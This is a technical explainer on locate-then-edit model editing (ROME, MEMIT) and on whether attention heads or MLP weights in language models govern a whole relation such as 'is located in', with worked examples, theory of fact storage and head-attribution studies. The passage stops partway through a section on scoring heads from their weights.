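# Can model editing target a whole relation? The search for attention heads and weight matrices that govern a class of facts

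## What a relation is, and how a fact is edited in a language model

Model editing methods change what a trained language model outputs about a fact by altering a small number of its weights, without retraining the model. A developer may want to correct an error, update an outdated fact, or remove something the model should not repeat. Most of these methods edit facts one by one, but facts come in types. For example, the location of Paris and the location of Marseille are two facts of the same type. If a model processed all facts of one type through the same identifiable part of the network, an editor could target that part and know in advance what a change there would do. Whether such a part exists depends first on what a fact, a relation and an edit are inside a language model.

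### Facts and relations

Researchers in this area write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (Paris, is located in, France). The relation is the middle term, which every fact of the same type shares. Different wordings, such as "is located in" and "is situated in", can express the same relation. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses this triple as its example and calls Marseille a neighbour of Paris, because the same relation links both cities to the same object.

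Experimenters represent a relation as a sentence template with a blank for the subject. Filling the blank with Paris gives the prompt "Paris is located in", and they count the fact as present in the model if the most probable continuation is "France". Triples also have a direction. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) reported that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

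### From the prompt to the answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Space Needle" becomes three tokens in GPT-2, the last of which is "le"; Paris needs only one. Each token starts out as a vector of numbers, and every layer of the network adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. For one token at layer l,

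h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is the output of the layer's attention heads and m(l) the output of its MLP layer (the feed-forward part). After the final layer, the model converts the residual stream at the last token of the prompt into a probability for each possible next token. In the example that last token is "in", so information about Paris has to travel there from an earlier position.

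Attention heads do this moving. A head has one pair of matrices, W_Q and W_K, that determines where it looks, meaning how much weight A(i,j) the head at token i gives to each earlier token j. A second pair, W_V and W_O, determines what it writes. The head's output at token i is

Σⱼ A(i,j) · W_O W_V xⱼ

with xⱼ the residual stream at token j. As Elhage and colleagues stress, the choice of tokens is separable from the content that the head copies, and the heads of a layer act independently, each adding its own output to the stream. This leaves two quite different ways for a head to be involved in a relation. It could look at the words "is located in" and write something that makes all country names more probable, or it could look at "Paris" and copy only the part of the vector that has to do with its country.

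An MLP layer, by contrast, works on each token separately. Leaving out normalisation, it computes k = σ(W_in x), where σ is a simple nonlinear function, and then multiplies k by a second matrix W. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory in which k is the key and the product Wk is the value the layer returns. These keys are unrelated to the keys in attention. At the token "Paris", the key would encode the subject, and the value would contain properties of Paris.

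### Causal tracing

To find out which of these many additions matter for a given fact, Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing, which runs the model on one prompt under three conditions. The clean run processes "Paris is located in" as usual, and the experimenter saves all internal states. For the corrupted run the experimenter adds random noise to the vector of the subject, and the probability of "France" falls. The restored run has the same noise, except that at one token and one layer the experimenter puts the saved clean state back and lets the rest of the computation continue from there. Two differences then measure the outcome:

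total effect = P(France | clean run) − P(France | corrupted run)

indirect effect = P(France | restored run) − P(France | corrupted run)

Hase and colleagues divide the indirect effect of a state by the total effect, which gives a scale from 0 (no recovery) to 1 (full recovery). A value near 1 means that restoring that state alone repairs nearly all of the damage.

Meng and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 facts it already completed correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right object from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring the output of any single MLP or attention layer had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers together. Recovery at the last subject token then peaked at 6.6 points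 for MLP outputs and 1.6 points for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the final token of the prompt. For some facts, a different subject token was decisive, such as "Mitsubishi" rather than "Electric" for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric.

From these results they proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network take in an encoding of the subject and add its stored properties to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers then copies the accumulated information to the last token. If so, the model would add the country, language and other properties of Paris at the token "Paris", before it processes any of the relation words.

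This form of tracing can reveal little about relations because it adds noise only to the subject. For example, a head that responds only to "is located in" and makes all country names more probable has the same output in the clean and corrupted runs. Restoring that output changes nothing, so the head's indirect effect is zero no matter how much the answer depends on it.

### ROME, step by step

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), from the same paper, applies the hypothesis by changing the model's weights. To make the model complete "Paris is located in" with "Italy", ROME replaces the matrix W of one MLP layer with a new matrix Ŵ. In GPT-2 XL this is layer 18, chosen from the averaged traces. However, Hase and colleagues later found that the trace of a fact hardly predicts where an edit to it succeeds.

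The first step is to compute the key, k*. The experimenter runs the model on several short random texts that all end in "Paris", reads the MLP key at the last subject token each time, and averages these keys.

Next comes the value. Gradient descent, for at most 20 steps, searches for a vector z that would produce the new answer if the MLP layer returned it at the last subject token. The search minimises the sum of two terms:

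−log P(Italy | "Paris is located in", with z) + KL(predictions for "Paris is a" with z ‖ original predictions)

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it penalises changes in the model's predictions about what kind of thing Paris is. The search produces v*, but no weight has changed yet.

What remains is to find a matrix that returns v* for k* and disturbs the older memories as little as possible. Let the columns of K be the keys already in the layer, and the columns of V their values. ROME minimises ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk* = v*. If the original W was the best least-squares fit to the old pairs, it satisfies WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. With the added constraint, the method of Lagrange multipliers gives ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λ(k*)ᵀ for some vector Λ. Subtracting one equation from the other, and writing C for KKᵀ, leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λ(k*)ᵀ, or Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. The condition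 Ŵk* = v* then fixes Λ, and the full update is

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The added term is a column vector times a row vector, which makes it a matrix of rank one and gives the method its name. The column contains the difference between the desired and the current output, and the row determines which keys trigger that change. Nobody can list the keys that a model acquired in training, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 keys sampled from Wikipedia text. The scale of C doesn't affect the edit, because any constant factor cancels out.

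*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, a method for editing thousands of facts at once. MEMIT spreads the change over a series of MLP layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model). It edits these layers from lowest to highest, and at each layer l it writes a fraction 1/(L − l + 1) of the remaining difference, where L is the highest edited layer, so that all the layers contribute about equally.

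Researchers call this family of methods locate-then-edit, and its basic design has changed little. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still describes the mainstream approach as editing the second MLP matrix in early layers, with the key taken from the last token of the subject. The paper derives ROME, MEMIT and the newer AlphaEdit from a single objective that trades off new key-value pairs against old ones.

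### A worked example

For example, suppose the layer has two dimensions and W and C are both the identity matrix. The first coordinate of the output favours "France" and the second favours "Italy". Paris has the key k* = (1, 0), so the layer returns (1, 0), which favours "France". The edit should make it return v* = (0, 1) instead, which favours "Italy".

The difference v* − Wk* is (−1, 1), the row vector is (1, 0), and the denominator is 1. The added term is therefore [[−1, 0], [1, 0]], and the new matrix is Ŵ = [[0, 0], [1, 1]]. Suppose Marseille has the key (0.8, 0.6), which overlaps with Paris's key, and Milan has the key (0, 1), which does not.

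| Subject | Key | Output before | Output after | Share of the full change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Marseille | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | 0.8 |
| Milan | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

Nobody asked for a change to Marseille, yet its output moves by (−0.8, 0.8), which is 0.8 of the full change, and the toy model now places it in Italy. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derive the general expression for this share. For an edit at k* and any other key k, it is

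p(k*, k) = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C can reduce the leak. If the old memories gave more weight to Marseille's key m = (0.8, 0.6), for example with C = I + 9mmᵀ, the share would drop from 0.8 to about 0.19, because the update's direction would be nearly perpendicular to m.

An overlap of 0.8 is far higher than is typical between two subjects. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, measured an average cosine similarity of about 0.04 between the keys of different subjects in Qwen2.5-7B. Hu and colleagues, who compute p itself, find some overlap in every layer of every model they examined, with most values close to zero and a long tail of larger ones. An edit is more likely to affect related subjects than unrelated ones, which is why the ROME paper tests neighbours that share the old object, as Marseille does.

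### An address made of the subject

The models discussed here process text from left to right, so a token can draw only on the tokens before it. When the subject comes before the relation words, the key at the subject therefore cannot depend on the relation. For example, "Paris is located in" and "Paris has as its official language" produce the same key at "Paris", so p equals 1 and the edited layer returns the new value in full for both.

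*MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025) provides direct evidence. Dong and colleagues built one set of 100 edits with "John Smith" as the subject of every fact, and a second set with the same relations and objects but 100 different subjects. In the first set, the distance between keys was zero, and one matrix cannot return several values for the same key. In GPT-J, MEMIT succeeded on all of the edits with different subjects but only 27% of those about John Smith. In a run with smaller batches, ten edits to one subject pushed success below 50%. Ordinary fine-tuning showed no such drop (52% for the single subject, 47% for different ones), which suggests that the problem is how MEMIT addresses its memories. When Dong and colleagues searched for a single value that would serve all the facts about John Smith, success in GPT-J rose to 51%.

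Prompts that put the relation first, such as "The country that contains Paris is", are a partial exception because the key may then vary with the wording. The variation seems small. Liu and colleagues measured keys in Qwen2.5-7B for the same fact in statement, question and instruction form, and found similarities of 0.88 to 0.92. ROME also averages its key over random opening texts, which removes most of what a particular relation might contribute.

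The update is therefore keyed to the subject. The relation affects it only through v*, which was found using a prompt containing that relation. Whether the other facts about Paris remain intact depends on what later layers extract from the new vector, and the KL term protects only the continuation of "Paris is a". An edit to one fact can over-generalise, meaning that it also changes others, such as other relations of the same subject.

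### Two aims, and four tests

Knowing how a model processes a relation could help with two kinds of edit. The first changes a single fact through the mechanism of its relation, for example so that the model places Paris in Italy but its answers about the city's language and history stay the same. The second changes every fact of a relation at once. A developer might want a model to answer all location questions with a continent instead of a country, or to stop giving out any private individual's home address.

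A component that does the same work for all subjects is a natural target for changing the whole relation, but changing it to edit a fact about Paris would also affect other subjects. Editing a single fact would require a key that combines the subject and the relation, and ROME's key supplies only the subject.

A relation mechanism is a component or small set of components that plays the same causal role for every subject of one relation and has little effect on other relations. A candidate must pass four tests.

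1. It must be shared across subjects. A head that matters for the location of Paris should matter to a similar degree for Marseille and Milan, and for cities that the experimenter did not use to find it.
2. It must be particular to one relation. Disabling an entire layer may destroy the model's knowledge of locations, but if languages and professions go with it, the result is no evidence of a mechanism for location.
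3. It must be causally responsible for the answers. An outside classifier may be able to recover the relation from some internal state that the model itself never uses, so the experimenter has to intervene on the component and observe that the answers change.
4. It must be a place where edits have predictable effects. Before changing the weights, the experimenter should be able to say which facts will change and which will not. A component can pass the causal test and still fail here, for instance if other parts of the network compensate for the change or if the same weights also serve facts that nobody thought to check.

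## What theory says about where a relation could be stored

Training a language model to predict the next token doesn't require the machinery for a relation such as "is located in" to end up in one place. Theorists investigate which arrangements are possible by constructing weights for small transformers that recall a set of facts perfectly. Only some of these networks contain a relation mechanism, even though they all give the same answers.

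### Two matrices in series

Suppose a vector x passes through a matrix A and then a matrix B, so that the output is BAx. The first output coordinate favours "France" and the second favours "Italy". Take

A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], B = [[2, 0], [0, 1]], BA = [[2, 2], [0, 1]]

An editor wants to swap the two countries for every input, so the product has to become [[0, 1], [2, 2]]. Changing only B, to [[0, 1], [2, 0]], achieves this, and so does changing only A, to [[0, 0.5], [2, 2]]. In general, if the matrix C is the desired change to the output and B is invertible, replacing B with CB has the same effect as replacing A with B⁻¹CBA.

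Testing the answers can't distinguish the two edits. Switching off A or B doesn't help either, because the output is zero in both cases. In an attention head, W_V and W_O form such a pair. They act one after the other, and no other component receives the vector that passes between them, so any change within the range of W_O could be made in either matrix. In an MLP layer, the nonlinear function σ separates the two matrices, so moving an edit from one to the other is no longer exact. If other components also receive the intermediate vector, the two edits have different side effects, because changing the earlier matrix changes the input to those components. It is therefore not very surprising that edits can succeed in layers that causal tracing doesn't point to.

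Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the alternative explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It contained 85 sub-networks that each computed XOR perfectly on their own, and the neurons of each could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. When the researchers widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of such explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number, which might be evidence against a similar abundance in language models, since they have so much to learn.

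However, there is some evidence at larger scale that structurally different circuits can have the same function. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports such circuits in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in pretrained models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

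### Facts in attention matrices or in the MLP layer

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, worked out how large a transformer must be to store a table of facts. Their task has S subjects and R relations, with one answer for each subject-relation pair. A prompt contains one subject token and one relation token among irrelevant tokens, and the model has to output the answer. The model has one attention layer, optionally followed by one MLP layer. They assume that the token embeddings are fixed random vectors and that no two relations share an answer.

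The building block is an associative memory. To make a matrix return the vector u_f(x) for the input vector e_x, one adds their outer product to it:

W = Σₓ u_f(x) eₓᵀ

Multiplying W by e_x gives u_f(x) plus contributions from the other pairs, which are small because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Nichani and colleagues prove that if all the outputs are different, a d × d matrix can store a number of pairs proportional to d², up to logarithmic factors.

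For the full task, let H be the number of heads, d_h their dimension, m the width of the MLP layer and D the largest number of different answers that any relation has. With ≳ for "at least, up to logarithmic factors", the main conditions are:

- attention only: d ≳ max(R, D) and H·d_h ≳ S + R
- attention and MLP: m·d ≳ S·R and H·d_h ≳ S + R

The second case also requires m to be at least roughly the largest number of facts that share an answer. If the conditions hold, then with high probability over the random embeddings, some choice of weights lets the model answer every prompt correctly. When D is no larger than R, the attention condition matches the popular summary that either the attention parameters or the MLP parameters must grow in proportion to the number of facts. When D is larger than R, the theorem requires more attention parameters than that.

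In the attention-only network, W_O W_V maps "Paris" to the sum of the vectors for all the answers about Paris, such as "France" and "French". It maps "is located in" to the sum of the vectors for all countries. The two results are added at the last token, where "France" gets a contribution from both, while "French" and "Italy" each get a contribution from only one. The term for "is located in" adds the same vectors for every subject, so it resembles a relation mechanism. But the matrix also contains terms for other tokens, and the head as a whole isn't specific to any one relation.

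In the network with an MLP layer, attention adds the vectors for "Paris" and "is located in", and the MLP layer maps each such sum to an answer. The sum acts as a key that, unlike ROME's, includes the relation as well, so it would suit an edit to a single fact. Changing the whole relation would take S separate edits, because the network stores a separate entry for each city.

Nichani and colleagues also trained models of different shapes on 1,024 random facts (32 subjects and 32 relations). Accuracy stayed near 100% as they traded MLP parameters for attention parameters, provided attention kept enough capacity to pick out the right tokens. MLP and attention capacity are therefore interchangeable, though this result doesn't establish where any particular trained model stores its facts.

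They also prove that, in a simplified model with many more subjects than relations, training passes through a stage in which the prediction depends only on the relation. At that stage, the model responds to a question about the capital of France by spreading its probability over all capitals, and it learns to use the subject only later.

A designer can choose in advance where a transformer stores facts. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) inserts MLP layers that already contain facts into transformers. Four restrictions were together sufficient for the transformers to use those facts, including removing the residual connections and fixing the attention layer's value and output matrices to the identity. The facts can then be edited by replacing the whole MLP layer, which achieved an editing score above 0.99 in *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) with up to 10% of the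 facts changed. Ordinary language models keep their residual connections and train those attention matrices, so their designers have no guarantee of where facts are stored.

### Facts in the subject's own vector

A third possibility appears once training can shape the embeddings. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) considers N subjects and R relations, where each relation maps the subjects one-to-one onto the same N attributes. Each attribute has a code of 6 log₂N entries, each +1 or −1. A subject's embedding is a stack of R of these codes, one for each relation. For Paris, the location block would contain the code for "France" and the language block the code for "French". A relation's embedding contains only its number j.

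Attention adds the two embeddings, so the MLP receives the whole stack together with j. For each block ℓ it computes a penalty f = 2|j − ℓ| and passes every entry v of the block through

[v − f]₊ − [−v − f]₊, where [z]₊ = max(z, 0)

In the requested block, the penalty is 0 and the result is v. In all other blocks, the penalty is at least 2, so both terms are zero. For example, say the location block of Paris is (1, −1) and its language block is (1, 1). A question about location then returns (1, −1) from the first block and (0, 0) from the second, so the MLP selects an answer without storing any itself.

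Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, for N subjects and R relations, 6R log₂N + 1 embedding dimensions are enough, with an MLP whose width is proportional to R log N. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, that is 1,153 dimensions for 65,536 facts. The total parameter count is about the same as with a lookup in the MLP, because the facts are stored in the embedding table instead.

They give two other selectors for the same kind of stack, which differ sharply in what they let an editor do. One uses a separate attention head for each relation, which copies its block from the subject only if the prompt contains that relation. Such a head is a relation mechanism in the full sense, so switching it off would remove that relation for all subjects. The other has two heads per layer and represents each relation's number in binary. Each layer reads one digit and deletes the blocks that don't match it,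 so 16 relations need four such layers after an initial copying layer. Every head in those four layers serves half of the relations.

These are existence proofs, so the researchers also trained one-layer transformers to test whether gradient descent produces something similar. With learned embeddings, 128 dimensions were enough for all 16 relations, compared with 512 for random embeddings. They then froze a trained network, drew new random facts and calculated subject embeddings to encode them. The frozen MLP correctly answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts. This is good causal evidence for a general selector, at least in this small setting.

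It is unclear why training favours such an arrangement. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to memorise which nodes of a graph are neighbours. On a small graph, a plain lookup table could form within 2 steps of gradient descent, while the structured embeddings took about 100, yet training ended with the structured embeddings. The same networks could have held a lookup table, which would have been about as compact. The researchers suspect that this kind of storage makes editing harder because the stored facts depend on each other, but they leave the question to future work.

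### Superposition

All of these stacks assume that there is room for a separate block per relation. A space of m dimensions contains only m mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model probably represents far more properties than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if it tolerates some interference between them. A feature here is any property the network represents, for instance that the prompt asks for a location. The toy model compresses n features x into m dimensions and tries to recover them:

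h = Wx, y = [Wᵀh + b]₊

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) notes that the feature vectors can all be perpendicular only while the network represents at most m features; with more, some have to overlap.

A network can represent three relations in two dimensions by placing them 120° apart, with w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) and w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2), so that the dot product of any two is −1/2. If only the first relation is active, Wᵀh is (1, −1/2, −1/2). With b = 0, the output is (1, 0, 0), which recovers the relation perfectly. If the first two are active together, the output recovers each at half strength. The arrangement therefore works well for features that rarely occur together.

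It is much less convenient for an editor. Suppose an edit adds δw₁ᵀ to a later matrix that reads h, in order to change the output for the first relation by δ. The outputs for the other two relations then change by −δ/2 each. Choosing a different row vector can't protect both of them, because w₂ and w₃ span the plane. The neurons aren't specific to one relation either. Switching off the first neuron removes the first relation and reduces the other two to three quarters of their strength.

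Ravfogel and colleagues observed relations interfering in this way when they gave their network too few dimensions. With 16 relations in 48 dimensions, it answered 59% of questions correctly, and 84% of its errors were the right subject's answer to a different relation, compared with 0.37% expected from random errors. Over-generalisation to other relations of the same subject could have a similar cause, though Ravfogel and colleagues did not edit their networks.

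Hu and colleagues found that in real models, keys overlap less as the models get larger, but the damage to an old fact adds up over successive edits. Their keys represent subjects, so the measurements don't show how much the relations overlap.

### Traces of the stack in pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for stacked answers in five pretrained language models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. For each relation, they fitted a linear map with a constant term to predict the output vector of the answer's first token from the model's internal vector at the subject. This map is closely related to the linear relational maps that others had fitted earlier. They used 80% of the subjects for fitting and the rest for testing.

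Their measure is the mean reciprocal rank. The probe ranks every token in the vocabulary, and the right one scores 1 divided by its rank, so a rank of 2 scores 0.5. At the best layer, the average over the five models was 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies, 0.56 for buildings, 0.55 for programming languages and 0.44 for films. For people, the score was already 0.44 at the input embeddings, but the later layers add a good deal.

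Some of this comes from easy relations such as gender, which have few possible answers. On T-REx, a collection of Wikipedia facts, the probes for three of the models ranked the right token first in 53 to 55% of cases, compared with 14 to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. The answer can therefore often be read from the subject's vector. The probes do not show that the model reads it there, and Ravfogel and colleagues describe this part of their evidence as correlational. A successful probe also does not locate the selector, which is the part that would belong to the relation.

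Natural text differs from the toy data in ways that could change the outcome. Relations are correlated (a person's birthplace helps predict their language), some facts occur thousands of times more often than others, and names take up several tokens. Nichani and colleagues leave open whether larger models use constructions like theirs. Depending on the candidate, switching off a single attention head should remove one relation, half the relations, or a mixture of subjects and relations that happen to share a matrix.

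## Attention heads that respond to a relation

Any of these arrangements could exist in a pretrained language model, so researchers have measured what individual attention heads contribute to the answers. Unlike causal tracing, a method that decomposes a single ordinary run can also detect heads that attend only to the relation words.

### Direct logit attribution

Before a language model computes probabilities, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit. The probability of a token is proportional to e raised to its logit, so a lead of 1 makes a token about 2.7 times as probable as its rival. The logit of a token v is the dot product of the final residual stream with a fixed vector u_v, after a normalisation step that amounts to dividing the stream by a number s. Because the stream is a sum of outputs, the logit is a sum as well, and every head h has its own share in it:

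contribution of head h to token v = u_v · a_h / s

Direct logit attribution computes how much each attention head directly contributes to each token's logit. For example, a head that adds 2 to the logit for "France" and 0 to the logit for "Italy" multiplies the odds of "France" over "Italy" by e², or about 7.4. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers usually subtract the head's average contribution across the vocabulary.

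Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, took the decomposition one step further. A head's output at the last token t is a weighted sum over the earlier tokens, which means that its share also divides by source token:

contribution of token k through head h = A(t,k) · u_v · W_O W_V x_k / s

Summing this separately over the subject tokens and the relation tokens gives two numbers for each head. The first is large if the head copies the country from "Paris", and the second is large if the head responds to "is located in".

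Direct logit attribution measures only what a head adds directly to the final scores. If a later layer transforms the head's output into the answer, the method attributes the result to the later layer. Splitting a head's contribution by source token shows which positions the head drew from, but the information at those positions may have come from other tokens. For example, earlier heads may already have moved information about Paris to the token "located" by the time a later head attends to it.

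### Two lists that overlap in one answer

Chughtai and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote 106 prompts for ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", and kept only prompts for which the right answer's logit was among the model's ten highest. It was usually the highest. For each prompt they also compiled two lists of other tokens to track. One had further facts about the subject, such as "Rome" or "ancient" for the Colosseum, and the other had answers that the same relation has for other subjects, such as "Albania" or "Egypt".

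They classified the heads by comparing the average contributions of the subject tokens and the relation tokens to the right answer. They called a head a subject head for a relation if the subject tokens contributed more than ten times as much as the relation tokens, and a relation head if the reverse was true. All other heads are mixed. The factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary, as they acknowledge, and the boundary of the mixed group is blurred.

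Subject heads raise the model's score for facts about the subject, often regardless of the question. For example, L22H17 (head 17 in layer 22) raises the score for "basketball" when the subject is a basketball player, but does not raise other sports for other people. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still contributed noticeably to the score for "basketball". A few heads adapt to the question through their attention. L17H2, for instance, attends more to the subject when the answer should be a country or a city. These heads resemble the relation-specific heads in one of Ravfogel and colleagues' constructions. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of such cases, all for facts about countries, and consider the mechanism relatively unimportant in their data.

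Relation heads raise the scores of many answers of the right type, but not the correct one in particular. On the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the strongest relation head gave its highest scores to "games" and "roles". "Soccer" came sixth and "basketball" thirty-first, shortly after "violin". This head therefore seems to promote things one can play, a wider category than sports.

Mixed heads respond to both the subject and the relation. For example, on "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the subject tokens in head L23H22 contribute more to "French" (1.23) than to "France" (1.18). But the relation tokens contribute more to "France" (0.42) than to "French" (0.31), which puts "France" ahead in the head's total, 1.59 to 1.53.

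The MLP layers at the last token behave like relation heads with a broader range. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, their summed output raised the first tokens of Niger and Burkina Faso most, followed by Georgia, and France did not stand out. Individual neurons may be more specific to a relation than these sums.

The model's top output tokens reflect both lists. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", "France" ranked first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third. Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%, excluding several components that lowered it.

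Chughtai and colleagues call a computation additive if several components each raise the score of the right answer, if their outputs differ in kind, and if the sum favours the right answer even when the individual components don't. The trained model works in almost the same way as the attention-only network that Nichani and colleagues constructed.

### An addition with invented logits

The numbers in this table are invented. They show contributions to four possible continuations of "Paris is located in".

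| Component | France | French | Italy | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Relation head | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Mixed head | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MLP layers | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Sum | 5.3 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

"France" has the highest total, by 1.8, because it is the only token that every component raises substantially. None of the four components ranks it first. The subject head and the mixed head rank "French" first, the relation head ranks "Italy" first and the MLP layers rank "Spain" first. If these were the only four tokens, "France" would have a probability of 73%.

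Without the relation head, the sums are 3.8 for "France", 3.4 for "French", 1.4 for "Italy" and 1.7 for "Spain". "France" still comes first, with a probability of 53%. The model's main error would be to give a different fact about Paris ("French") rather than the wrong country. Removing the subject head instead leaves "France" at 3.3, "Italy" at 3.0 and "Spain" at 3.1, so the model would still favor countries but would barely distinguish between them.

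### Testing the relation heads

To find out how much each group matters in the real model, Chughtai and colleagues removed its direct contribution to the logits and measured the model's loss, which is low when the right answer has a high probability. They left the paths through later layers intact because those layers tend to compensate for a missing component, which hides its importance. The table gives the increase in loss for four of the relations.

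| Relation | Loss before | Subject heads removed | Relation heads removed | Mixed heads removed | MLP layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| is in the country of | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| is a professor at the university of | 0.62 | +128% | +503% | +79% | +714% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

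The loss for countries rises by 710%, from 0.51 to about 4.1. If the loss is the usual negative natural logarithm of the probability, a typical probability for the right country falls from 60% to under 2%. The relation heads for macronutrients hardly matter, so the importance of such heads can vary greatly between relations.

A second experiment tested whether relation heads carry information about the subject. The researchers took the outputs of the five strongest relation heads on a prompt about one athlete and inserted them while the model processed a prompt about another. If those outputs contained information about the first athlete, the model should have become worse at naming the second athlete's sport. For the sport relation, performance didn't change on average. For countries, the probability of the right answer didn't fall either, although its lead over the other prompt's answer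 shrank slightly. In Pythia-2.8B, a relation head therefore has nearly the same effect for every subject.

The result is weaker in a larger model. In Pythia-6.9B, the head L26H6 raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation words. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that an earlier head had copied facts about the athlete to the word "sport", where L26H6 then read them. When they blocked all attention from the relation tokens to the subject, L26H6 again raised the same set of sports for everyone. It remained the most important relation head for many sport prompts. They conclude that larger models may well use more sophisticated circuits. Their main evidence comes from one fairly small model and very categorical facts such as sports and countries.

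### A head that passes the country on

For some facts, attention may deliver only the subject's name, with the answer appearing later in the model. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, completes prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". They combined 15 templates with 15 countries and, for one head at a time, replaced its output with the average over all 225 prompts. Because the average isn't specific to any country, the drop in the capital's logit measures how much the head's output for that prompt matters.

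Two heads that stood out, L9H8 and L10H0, attend mainly to the country. The more attention they give it, the more strongly their output points towards the country's name, with correlations of 0.77 for L9H8 and 0.90 for L10H0. They mostly move "France" to the last token, and at the end of layer 9 the model still gives "France" a higher probability than "Paris". The MLP in layer 10 reverses the order. Lv and colleagues separated its output into a weighted sum of the head outputs and a remainder. Within the plane spanned by the vectors for the two names, the remainder closely matched the direction from the country's name to the capital's (cosine similarity 0.946). If the remainder is much the same for all countries, it would be another candidate for a relation mechanism, though in an MLP layer rather than a head.

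Direct logit attribution would miss this layer's effect on the answer. The layer's full output is nearly perpendicular to the vectors for both names, and decoding it on its own gives each name a probability of about zero. Lv and colleagues advise caution in reading the outputs of MLP layers and heads this way.

L9H8 is the more specialised of the two heads. Its matrices W_V and W_O map the vectors of some countries directly to their capitals, even when the input is the country's initial vector from layer 0. L9H8 is active mainly on prompts about countries and inactive in the other tasks Lv and colleagues tried. L10H0 is active in many tasks, including some that require no factual knowledge.

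This specificity concerns the kind of subject at least as much as the relation. A head that passes on country names could be just as useful for a prompt about the official language of France as for one about its capital. Inactivity on prompts about, for example, products and their developers doesn't rule this out. The decisive test is to compare several relations of the same subjects, because an edit to "has the capital" could damage those other facts.

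### Scoring heads from their weights

Experiments on prompts cover only the prompts that someone thought to try. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, avoid this by reading what a head does from its weights. Their method, MAPS, uses a formula that Elhage and colleagues had proposed earlier. Take the initial vector e_s of a source token s, pass it through the head's W_V and W_O, and compare the result with the vector u_t of every possible output token t:

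M(s,t) = u_t · W_O W_V e_s

The row of M for "France" lists how much the head would raise each vocabulary token's score if it attended only to "France". Computing M requires no prompt, though the researchers first pass the initial vectors through the model's first MLP layer in all but one of their models.

To score a head for a relation, they collect pairs of single tokens, such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo), and calculate the share of pairs for which the object is among the k highest entries in the subject's row:

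φ = (number of pairs with t among the top k for s) / (number of pairs)

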